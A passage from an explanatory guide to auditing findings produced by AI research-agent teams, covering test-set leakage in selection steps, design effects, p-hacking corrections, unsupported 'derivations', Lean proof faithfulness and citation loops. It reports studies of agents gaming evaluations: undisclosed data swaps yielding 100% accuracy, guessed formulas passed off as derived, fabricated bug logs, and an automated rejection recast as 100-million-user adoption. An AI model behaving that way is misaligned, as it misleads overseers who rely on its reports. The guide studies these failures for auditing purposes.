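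In the first test, on benchmark choice, Luo and colleagues gave each system 20 versions of the task, from easy to extremely hard, under random names, and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of the list's order. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across the difficulty levels when it saw no earlier scores. When it could see the best previous score on each version, the share of its picks from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

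To check for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a score well above 80% or 70% would be suspicious. They found no case of a system peeking at the test data. (Kasirzadeh says in a talk about the work, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that the systems do peek, but the paper doesn't support this.) They did find that the AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs after replacing the supplied data with a subset or with data it had generated, and that its papers didn't always disclose the change.

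The test for metric misuse used two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors that worsened the results on one or the other. Neither system consistently picked the measure with the better result. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure came first in the instructions, and The AI Scientist v2 often used its own measures instead.

The clearest fault was post-hoc selection. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each have a reward function, a step that compares finished experiments and picks the one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst, with the training, validation and test scores all in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the others unchanged. A system that ignored the test set would have kept its choice. Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with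 the best validation score 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the figure fell from 82% to 31.5%. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst validation score, which now had the best test score, 49% of the time, up from 0%.

Both systems are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The reversal test is still useful because a team can run it on its own selection step in an afternoon. If swapping the test scores changes which experiment the step selects, the reported test scores are too high on average.

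### 150 results from three models

Many results may come from only a few independent cases. Suppose report 90 in the invented corpus tests the Repetition Law on three models, using 50 prompts from the old task for each. The average loss is 4 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across the 150 results. If all 150 were independent, the 95% interval would run from 2.4 to 5.6 points, and the law would appear well supported.

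Results from the same model tend to be alike, however, because they share its training data, its architecture and the luck of its training run. With m results per model and a correlation of ρ between results from the same model, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. Dividing 150 by 15.7 leaves about 10 independent cases. The interval becomes four times as wide and now runs from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 2.3. Even this wider interval is optimistic, because three models are too few to estimate the correlation well.

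More prompts would hardly help. With 500 prompts per model, the 1,500 results would still be worth about 10 independent cases, because the number of independent cases can't exceed the number of models divided by the correlation (here 3 / 0.3). The agents would have to test more models. Three versions of one base model wouldn't be enough, because they share most of their training.

The right unit for counting independent cases depends on the claim. If report 90 claims only that these three trained models lost accuracy on the old task, the unit is the prompt and the narrow interval is fair, but if it claims that repetition causes forgetting in small language models, the unit is the model. Agents can easily make the first claim in the results section and the second in the abstract, in which case the interval should be recalculated with models as the unit.

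Human researchers make this mistake too. Luo and colleagues report 200 trials for each condition of their reversal test, but these are 20 projects with ten repeats each, and their significance tests treat all 200 as independent. The shift from 0% to 49% is large enough to remain significant under a stricter count, but Agent Laboratory's shift would be close to the border of significance if the ten repeats of each project counted as only one case.

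Leaving out each case in turn is a quick way to check whether a result depends on a single case. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this on 31 classification tasks in *The Implementation Lottery*. They compared code selected by an automated process with fresh programs written for the same idea, to see how much of the score came from the idea. In a prespecified secondary comparison, the selected code beat fresh programs written by agents by 0.45 accuracy-equivalent points, but by only 0.14 when the most influential task was left out. When they counted only programs that followed the idea faithfully, leaving out one task reduced the advantage from 0.33 points to 0.01.

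In a corpus, one run can also look like many cases because several reports cite it, which is a matter for tracing citations.

### From the logs to a corrected finding

An audit of a finding should begin with a list of all the runs, because the finished report seldom gives enough information to count the attempts. Luo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 200 projects, half of which had post-hoc selection. It detected 32% of the affected projects from the paper alone and 67% when it also had the logs and code, while its false-alarm rate stayed at about a quarter. Since it missed a third of them even with the logs and code, an auditor shouldn't just ask a model whether the selection was fair. It is safer to list the runs from the experiment tracker, job queue and output folders, and count them.

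The files will often be incomplete. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, typical pipelines keep no record of the comparisons an agent has discarded. *AutoScientists*, however, describes a log of every completed experiment, open to all agents, and a separate registry of failed directions. Du and Chung instruct agents to record each hypothesis with its data split, test, outputs and status, and to mark which hypotheses the evidence has falsified. If the auditor can't recover the number of attempts behind a finding, they should treat it as a hypothesis again.

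The count should include every attempt that could have produced the reported result. Each new seed, metric, subset or exclusion is another attempt, and so is extending an experiment after looking at the results. Attempts by other agents on the same question count too.

The list has three runs for report 17. Suppose they differ only in their seeds, and that accuracy on the old task fell by 7 points in one, fell by 0.5 in another and rose by 0.3 in the third. Each run is one independent case, so there are three cases. The average loss is 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 7.5 points to a loss of 12.3. Repetition may still cause forgetting, but these runs aren't enough to establish it.

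This recalculation works when the attempts are comparable. When an agent has chosen among very different analyses, Gunsilius and colleagues offer another method, which uses the fact that an agent can start again from the same prompt. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They sort the samples into those where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one and those where it is higher. Then they restart the agent on samples from both groups and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If p is the reported p-value, a the share of restarts that return to the analysis on favourable samples and b the share on the others, then

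corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the agent reported p = 0.03 and chooses the same analysis again on 60% of the favourable samples but only 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant. If the agent chooses the same analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value doesn't change.

In simulations, this correction brought the false-positive rate down to close to 5%. The method also shows why an agent's own account of its restraint isn't enough. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it returned to its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. However, the method requires many restarts, and after a vague request the agent may hardly ever choose the same analysis twice. The correction also covers only one agent's choices,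 so it can't account for a team's decision about which results to write up.

The last step is to repeat the result on fresh data. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a good routine. The system first runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. After the search, it reruns the top few candidates with seeds that weren't used to choose them, and it credits a gain only if it clearly exceeds the noise. The agents in *AutoScientists* retest a gain on a second seed only if it falls within the measured noise. This takes less compute, but in a long search the luckiest of many equally good candidates can score outside the noise band, so retesting every winner would be safer.

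Fresh seeds protect only against luck in training. If the agents have used the same test set for a month, the retest also needs new test questions, and a claim about small models in general needs models that the team hasn't used yet. The team should decide on the analysis before the retest, although *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that this is hard to enforce when anyone can rerun a released model.

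### What small exploratory studies are good for

Someone who runs an agent team might object that these demands would stop research before it starts. New ideas usually begin with a few small runs, and a team that required large samples for every idea would try far fewer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, argue that research agents already focus too much on the final score and too little on what they learn along the way. They compare good exploration to fuzz testing, in which a program feeds altered inputs to software and uses partial progress to decide what to try next.

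The objection is right about exploration. Only 10% of the 200 hypotheses are true, compared with 40% of the 15 that tested positive. A round of small, weak tests has quadrupled the share of true hypotheses, which is an excellent result for so little effort. But a positive result is still more likely to be false than true, so it is a poor basis for a law. Small studies are therefore a good way to choose what to test next, provided the team doesn't also count them as support. He et al. likewise combine open exploration with protected validation, which uses data the agents can't see during their search. They propose experiments to measure whether this reduces false discoveries.

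The follow-up should be an experiment that could disprove the hypothesis. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents can produce many plausible positive results, and that more analysis of the same data can't replace controls and independent replication. A suitable test of the Repetition Law would be to train new models with and without repeated data for the same total number of steps, using enough seeds to detect a drop of a few points.

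Negative results from small studies need the same care. In the example, the weak tests missed 14 of the 20 true hypotheses, which are now among the 185 negative results. An agent that finds one of those 14 in a list of failed ideas may conclude that the idea is false, even though the test had only a 30% chance of detecting the effect. Each entry in the list should therefore give the sample size and the smallest effect the test could reliably have detected.

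Report 17 could stay in the corpus as an exploratory report that includes all three runs. Report 58 could then cite it as a reason to test whether repetition causes forgetting, but not as evidence that it does.

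## Check whether a stated derivation supports its conclusion

An agent may write in a report that it "derived" a result from a mechanism. This makes the claim sound firmer than a measurement, because a valid derivation would also cover untested cases. But agents can use "derived" to mean at least five different things.

| What the agent has | What it establishes | How "derived" can overstate it |
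|---|---|---|
| Proof | The conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms | The agent proved a weaker statement than the one in the abstract |
| Derivation from stated assumptions | The conclusion holds wherever the assumptions hold | The abstract leaves out the assumptions |
| Fitted curve | A formula matches data the agent had already seen | The report puts the formula first and presents the data as confirmation |
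| Explanation offered after the result | The result has at least one possible cause | The report presents the explanation as a prediction |
| Analogy | Two subjects are alike in some respect | The agent takes a formula from one subject without checking that it applies to the other |

### Two laws from three points

Suppose an agent in the invented corpus studies the team itself. In report 131, it counts the errors in equal batches of work by teams of one, two and four agents, and finds 10, 14 and 18. It explains that agents merge their work in pairs, so a team of N agents needs log₂N rounds of merging (one round for two agents, two for four, three for eight). Each round adds four errors to the ten that a single agent makes. The agent then "derives" the law

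errors = 10 + 4 log₂N

and points out that it fits all three counts exactly. An auditor can test this derivation with six checks.

The auditor should first list every assumption, including unstated ones. Report 131 assumes that each round of merging adds the same number of errors, however much text is merged, and that agents never catch each other's mistakes. Assumptions are hardest to spot when the agent presents them as common knowledge. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model, and found an important claim without adequate support in every one. In one proof, the model introduced a false claim as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". An automatic search for such phrases, with a second model judging the hits, found the problem in only four of the eight proofs.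 In the other four, the model had used a real result where its conditions didn't hold, so the auditor also has to check the conditions of each result the derivation uses.

Next, the auditor marks the step where the derivation uses each assumption. In report 131, merging in pairs explains the log₂N, but no assumption explains why each round adds four errors. The agent got that number from the counts. A model can also jump to an answer it already knows. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to derive how a quantity called the central charge depends on a parameter λ. The model's working simplifies to a central charge of 2 for every λ, but its next line gave the correct formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, after what the model called "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)".

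The third check is to count the free parameters, which are the numbers an agent can adjust to fit the data. The formula has two, the 10 and the 4, so the three counts leave only one to test it. Even that test is weak if the agent chose the logarithm after seeing the counts. A quadratic has three free parameters and can pass through any three points. Here it is

errors = 14/3 + 6N − (2/3)N²

The table compares both formulas with a straight line.

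| Team size | Errors counted | 10 + 4 log₂N | 14/3 + 6N − (2/3)N² | 8 + (18/7)N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18.3 |
| 8 | not tested | 22 | 10 | 28.6 |
| 10 | not tested | 23.3 | −2 | 33.7 |

The first two formulas fit the data perfectly but predict 22 and 10 errors for eight agents, so the data don't establish either law. The straight line is slightly off, but this is little evidence against it, because a count of 14 typically varies by three or four through chance alone if errors occur independently. The counts don't even establish that team size matters. If it made no difference, counts at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

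Fourth, the auditor checks whether a definition already contains the conclusion. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) defines circular reasoning as using the target conclusion, or an equivalent claim, as a premise in its own derivation. In an empirical report, a new term can hide this circularity. Suppose report 131 introduced "coordination depth" and calculated it as (errors − 10) / 4. The law "errors = 10 + 4 × coordination depth" would then hold for any error counts, because replacing the term with its definition reduces the law to "errors = errors". If the agent had measured coordination depth from the merge log, the law could have been false.

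The fifth check is to try limiting cases, which are simple or extreme values where the auditor knows roughly what the answer should be. The quadratic gives −2 errors for ten agents, so it can't be a general law. The logarithmic formula gives no such impossible value, so it passes this check, but it could still be wrong.

Finally, the auditor tries to derive a rival result from equally plausible assumptions. Suppose every batch starts with 14/3 errors, each agent adds 16/3, and each pair of agents catches 4/3 by reading each other's work. A team of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is exactly the quadratic above. For teams of up to four, this explanation is as good as the one about merging, and under it a team of eight would make fewer errors than a team of four.

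A fresh agent can attempt the rival derivation, but it should receive the assumptions without the conclusion, because models tend to prove whatever they are asked to prove. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that the strongest model in BrokenMath, a 2025 test, still produced proofs of false theorems about 29% of the time.

Report 131 therefore contains a fitted curve and an explanation added after the result was known. A few batches of work from teams of eight would help distinguish between the formulas, and a named law needs a prediction that can be tested in this way.

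### How often the working fails to support a right answer

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies correct answers that models reach by replacing an essential step with a shortcut, such as a guess or a pattern seen in a few cases. A model may cite an established theorem, but asserting a formula as "known" counts as a shortcut when the problem asks for its derivation. A panel of three models judged 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It flagged shortcuts in between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (the much older GPT-4.1) of each model's correct answers. Two thirds of the shortcuts in physics were guessed formulas, where the model proposes a plausible form and then fits or checks the constants, as the agent behind report 131 did.

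The panel's verdicts on individual solutions are unreliable. On solutions that human experts had also labelled, it missed 40 of 103 shortcuts and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 sound solutions, so about a third of its flags were mistakes. The misses and false flags largely cancel out in the totals, where the panel flagged 32% of the labelled solutions and the experts flagged 35%. The overall rates are therefore better evidence than the verdict on any one solution.

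Liu and colleagues tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory and found a lower rate. On average, the working failed to support 7.2% of correct answers, and the rate was close to zero for several of the strongest models. They excluded answers with too little working to assess, which may contain much of the guessing. Their result suggests that the best current models rarely make this mistake on well-defined problems. But a research corpus is a harder setting, and Ren and colleagues found that shortcuts rose from 2.2% of solutions on easy problems to 37.4% on the hardest set.

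Stricter instructions help, mainly by getting models to decline problems they can't solve rigorously. One version told the model to plan its derivation and mark each key step as derived or guessed. All versions let it answer that it could not solve the problem rigorously. As Ren and colleagues made the instructions stricter, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, while the share of problems the model declined to solve rose from 0% to 22.5%. Answers that were both correct and properly derived fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The overall result is still better for a corpus, because later agents are likely to miss a gap that isn't stated.

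### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

An agent can also get a real result and then explain it with a mechanism that its own data rule out. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a simulator of a light detector buried in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. One measure that works is the early fraction, the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one, which is higher for muons.

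Claude Opus 4.6 ran 20 episodes, five with each of four prompts. Prompt A contained the open question. Prompt B added a five-step procedure, including a section on what could be wrong. Prompt C gave the agents the early fraction and the physics behind it. Prompt D included an instruction to compare the early fraction with the spread of arrival times, and a false statement that electrons have the higher early fraction.

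Eulig found four episodes of "correct answer, wrong mechanism", three with prompt A and one with prompt D. In these, the result holds for the data the agent presented, but the explanation contradicts that data or claims to apply more widely than the evidence allows. All five agents with prompt C used the early fraction correctly. Of the other 15, only three found a timing measure that worked at all distances. Six avoided the timing question, mostly by counting photons, and two proposed measures that failed at long distances but stated this limit. The remaining four produced the wrong-mechanism episodes.

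The three agents with prompt A all made the mistake of measuring the share of photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time range. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons as muon events at close range, so a few late arrivals stretch the range and leave most of the photons in its first part. The agents interpreted this as a sharp early burst from electrons. Eulig recalculated the early fraction from the same events and found the opposite. At 10 metres, it was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

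In episode 19, with prompt D, the agent checked the planted statement against the data and rejected it as false, but it did not check its own reasons for choosing a measure. It chose the spread of arrival times as the best measure because, it said, the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, hardly more than the 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed the early fraction, saying the direction of the difference was unreliable, but its table had muons ahead at all three distances.

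Eulig proposes a test in which the auditor uses the explanation to predict which quantity should be larger under a condition the agent didn't use to support it, then checks the prediction against the data for that condition. For episode 19, the table already contained that data. Eight further episodes with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced three more wrong mechanisms. The test caught four of the seven wrong mechanisms in total, and recalculating the early fraction caught the other three. Eulig designed both checks after labelling the episodes, so these counts aren't a detection rate.

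The study is small. It used one simulator and older models, and one person labelled the episodes. In one Gemini episode, the contradiction was probably noise, because the agent's claim held when Eulig combined many runs. The test therefore needs enough data under the new condition. With prompt B, Opus 4.6 produced no wrong mechanisms, but both Gemini episodes had one. Most of those Opus agents also gave up on timing, so they had fewer explanations to get wrong. The study is good evidence that agents make this mistake, but it can't establish how often.

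### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

A much larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), examined how agents reach their conclusions. It covered more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are all now out of date. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify dissolved ions by adding reagents or to work out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements.

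The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of the agents' working records. It labelled each step it annotated as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and linked steps to each other, for example connecting a piece of evidence to a hypothesis it contradicts. On 25 records that people also labelled, the model agreed with the human labellers 95.7% of the time, and the human labellers agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

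| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and didn't use it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and didn't test it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 68% is the share of records in which an agent ignored some evidence at least once, not the share of evidence ignored. An agent whose first hypothesis was right may have had no reason to update it. Ignored evidence was most common in procedural tasks (82%), where the agents performed best, so many of these cases were probably harmless. The 7% is more worrying for a corpus because it suggests that agents seldom check the causes they propose against independent lines of evidence.

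A better framework around the model may not fix this. The choice between two ways of organising the agent's steps accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's measured reasoning ability. Current models may do better, but a team shouldn't assume so. For each explanation in a report, the auditor can ask which result would have contradicted it, then search the logs to see whether the agent looked for that result, or found it and didn't act on it.

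### What a machine-checked proof settles

AI systems have produced correct proofs of some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is roughly 17 million lines long, has no paper explaining it, and was endorsed by two Lean organisations the next day. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI also formulated in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments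 of ten earlier OpenAI results and found no confirmed, unresolved error in any main result. The fault in report 131 is therefore that nobody checked the derivation, and it would be the same fault if a person had written it.

Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, but someone still has to judge whether the code means the same as the prose. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses as an example the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which means that at some point the function is at least as high as at every other point. If an agent swaps the order of "some" and "every", the statement becomes "for every point, there is some point where the function is at least as high". This is trivially true because each point can be its own answer, so Lean will accept a proof of it.

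A formula in Lean may mean something different from the same formula on paper. For example, *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) notes that dividing by zero in Lean gives zero. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions, a risk that *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) discusses for its own formal proof.

Even experts make these mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote the main theorems of 50 papers in Lean by hand and reviewed them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11. They also found that another seven theorems were false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Formal statements written by an agent need at least as much scrutiny as those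 written by experts.

It helps to check whether a proof is complete separately from whether its formal statement matches the paper. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a system in which an ordinary program does the first check, using Lean, and a language model does the second. The model can misjudge the match, but it can't cause an unproved result to be counted as proved. The program has to look for added axioms and for "sorry", which marks a missing proof in Lean. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) tells its agents to leave such a gap in place rather than weaken the theorem until they can prove it.

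A formal proof settles less when the conclusion is an empirical law. An agent could easily prove in Lean that if a single agent makes ten errors, each round of merging adds four, and N agents need log₂N rounds, then N agents make 10 + 4 log₂N errors. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show that real teams behave this way, which is the doubt about report 131. Formalising the argument would still have some value, because the agent would have to write down every assumption. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) makes the same point.

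An auditor should state in the verdict how far the checking went. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a confirmed error, an unresolved gap, a missing step that a reader could fill in, and checking that was too shallow to decide. They also describe an early audit that wrongly reported an error in one of OpenAI's proofs because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success. An agent that audits reports from extracted text can make the same mistake, so it should check the original before recording an error.

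The only support Report 131 gives for its figure of four errors per round is the counts that the formula is supposed to explain. The report can keep the counts and present the formula as one of several that fit them, but it should not call the formula "derived".

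## Follow citations back to evidence from outside the corpus

Report 131 contained the counts behind its formula, but much of what agents write in a corpus has no data beside it, only a citation to an earlier report, which may itself rely on a citation. Such a chain should end at a root source, meaning the original observation, proof or outside document that supports the claim. For most findings in the invented corpus, the root source is a run, and the evidence is the run's files rather than what agents later wrote about it.

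A citation loop is a pattern of citations in which a claim appears to gain support although no new evidence enters. Journalists and intelligence analysts know a form of it as circular reporting, where one piece of information arrives by several routes and passes for several independent confirmations. A corpus can produce this effect in five ways:

- Several reports cite one root source, and a reader counts the reports.
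- An agent cites a report that only repeats the claim.
- An agent cites a report for something stronger than its evidence supports.
- Agents leave out reports with contrary results.
- Two documents cite each other, which is a true cycle and can happen only under certain conditions.

### One result counted five times

The harm is easy to calculate. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a run produces a result with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

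Suppose five reports repeat the result and an agent treats each as a separate finding. It multiplies the odds by 3 five times and gets 243 to 9, or 96%. The probability reaches 50% at the second report and 90% at the fourth. This would be correct if the five results were independent. But an agent that has read about the run will repeat the result whether or not the claim is true, so each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 25%.

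Reports that share a source can still add evidence, for instance if a second agent retrains the same model with new seeds. The design effect, used above for report 90, can roughly estimate how much they add. With a correlation of 0.5, five results have a design effect of 3, so they count as 1.67 independent results and the claim reaches about 41%. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives this correction for normally distributed errors, so it is only approximate for other kinds of evidence.

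Some current models can do this calculation when given the necessary facts. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources, and told them exactly how much reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning switched off, gave three fully dependent reports the weight of about 2.9 independent ones.

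A corpus rarely includes information about how its reports depend on each other. In an exploratory test, Shao and colleagues replaced the figures for dependence with a verbal description. Opus 5.5 then matched the full-information answer in only 319 of 998 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Exact matches were unlikely without the figures, but agents reading a corpus usually have even less information about dependence.

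Telling a model to count each source once only partly solves the problem. When all the reports from a source were fully dependent, this instruction cut Haiku's average squared error from 0.031 to 0.001. When the reports were independent, it raised the error of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol from almost nothing to 0.044, because both models followed it and discarded good evidence. An agent should therefore ignore repetitions but keep any new data.

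Other experiments suggest that repetition does sway models. According to *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), repeating an assertion can pressure a model about as much as several distinct speakers do. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read one shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when the group took a majority vote or a judge reviewed the original material.

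*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports more mixed results from over ten million trials with 12 models. Successive pieces of evidence had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, so the models did discount additional evidence to some extent. However, they were most easily persuaded of wrong answers they were already inclined to give. If agents on the same model share those inclinations, the agent that reads report 17 will be a poor check on the agent that wrote it.

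### How citations built up a claim about beta amyloid

Human researchers can create the same false support over many years. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the claim that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg searched 766 papers, found 242 that addressed the claim, and recorded each statement about it and the 675 citations offered in support. Greenberg classified the papers by whether they contained original data on the claim, and the citations by whether they were supportive, neutral or critical. A second researcher checked the data extracted from 17% of the papers.

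Four papers with original data supported the claim and had become authorities in the network. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that contradicted or weakened the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands.

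The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about 2 each. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain this, because the laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones. It never cited one of those two again, although it cited other original data on beta amyloid 104 times.

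People can leave out contrary results without meaning to. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems recalls citing three twin studies in talks for a year or two and forgetting a fourth that disagreed with them. The researcher had even worked with the scientists who ran the fourth study.

Most of the claim's apparent support came from papers without data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, but citation paths (chains of citations from one paper to the next) grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Paths multiply with each layer of citing papers. If five reports cite a run, five later reports each cite all of those, and five more each cite all of the second group, then the 15 reports create 125 full-length chains to one run. In Greenberg's network, 95% of all paths passed through four review papers by one research group.

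Researchers also changed the claim as they cited it. One early paper suggested that the beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the claim that they do come before other damage. Of the 37 citations for this idea about timing, 9 were to papers that did not mention the subject. Another paper had found no trace of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients, and traces in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

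Greenberg tested how much the omissions mattered by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary data available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers also became authorities.

The study examined citations and did not test whether the claim is true. A claim can be correct even if its literature is badly distorted. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes similar results for a type of lung surgery, where 51 follow-up studies cited each other heavily but only twice cited a paper questioning the operation. Neither case was chosen at random, so they show that researchers can build up a claim in this way, but not how often they do.

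### Twenty-six bugs that did not exist

Agents have already built up false claims by similar means. In the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, agents from several companies have their own computers, a group chat and shared goals. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro came to believe that its computer was full of bugs, when it was failing to press buttons correctly. This led another agent, OpenAI's o3, to start a document to track the bugs. Over several weeks, o3 logged 26 fictional bugs, with GPT-5 spending most of that time helping, and then wrote a "final report" about them.

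The biggest supposed bug was that Google Drive links stop working after the sixth use, and o3 made a graph of it. Tekofsky suspects that o3 made up the counts, and that the agents themselves were corrupting the links when they shortened their memories. A reader of the final report would have found a numbered list, a graph and two agents who agreed, but opening one link seven times would have tested the claim better than all of these.

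In a later Village project, agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the charity Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automated. The agents recorded the rejection in memory as proof that the tool was useful. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

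These are observations of individual incidents, without a control group, and the models in the bug story are now old. They show that the mechanism is real, but not how common it is in research teams. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) predicts two versions of this mechanism in AI-written science. In "ghost evidence accumulation", systems that share a biased literature cite each other as independent evidence. In "replication laundering", a claim passes from one AI system to another and returns as a confirmation. Chauhan acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of the second yet.

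A report can have a reference list without drawing on any outside source. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven research agents pseudoscientific claims with supposed evidence and asked for complete papers. A judge model then classified the references, some of which were probably invented. References to the prompt, the supplied evidence or files in the agent's own workspace made up 0.8% of the total in papers by Claude Code (running on Claude Opus 4.7) and 78.2% in papers by EvoScientist (running on GPT-5.4). None of the agents had a library of earlier reports to cite, so these figures don't measure how often reports cite each other, but they suggest that citation habits vary widely between systems.

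### When a true cycle is possible

If every report has a date and never changes after publication, no true cycle can form, because each citation leads to an earlier report and the chain can't return to its start. The first four patterns can all still occur in such a corpus, and they are probably the larger problem.

A citation cycle can form only if agents revise a document after others have cited it. Suppose the team in the invented corpus keeps a shared page called "Established findings". An agent adds the sentence "repetition causes forgetting" to the page without a source. Another agent cites the page for that sentence in report 104. A third agent notices that the sentence on the page has no source and cites report 104 for it. The page and the report now cite each other, and neither leads to a run. Memory files carry the same risk because agents keep rereading and rewriting them. Drafts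 that two agents prepare at the same time also carry it.

A page that is edited over time can end up citing a report that cites it. Saving every version of the page and having agents cite a particular version removes this cycle. Report 104 would then cite version 6 of the page, and version 7 would cite report 104. An auditor could follow the citations back to version 6 and find a sentence with no source. A simple program can search 1,000 citations for cycles almost instantly, but only if the citations include version numbers.

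Agents can also keep retrieving and summarising the same cluster of papers that cite each other, as *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes. The citations in the finished report may look normal, so the auditor has to look for this loop in the search logs.

### An audit of the Repetition Law

It is best to audit one claim at a time, as Greenberg did, because a report can give evidence for one claim and only repeat another. The auditor writes the claim as a single sentence, here "repeating training data causes small language models to forget old tasks", and searches the whole corpus for statements for or against it. Following only the citations from the framework would miss uncited reports.

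Suppose the search finds six reports before the framework. For each one, the auditor notes which reports it cites for the claim and whether it adds any evidence.

| Report | Cites for the claim | Evidence it adds | Type of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Nothing | Three runs on one model, two of them unreported | Original data |
| 58 | 17 | None | Repeats the claim |
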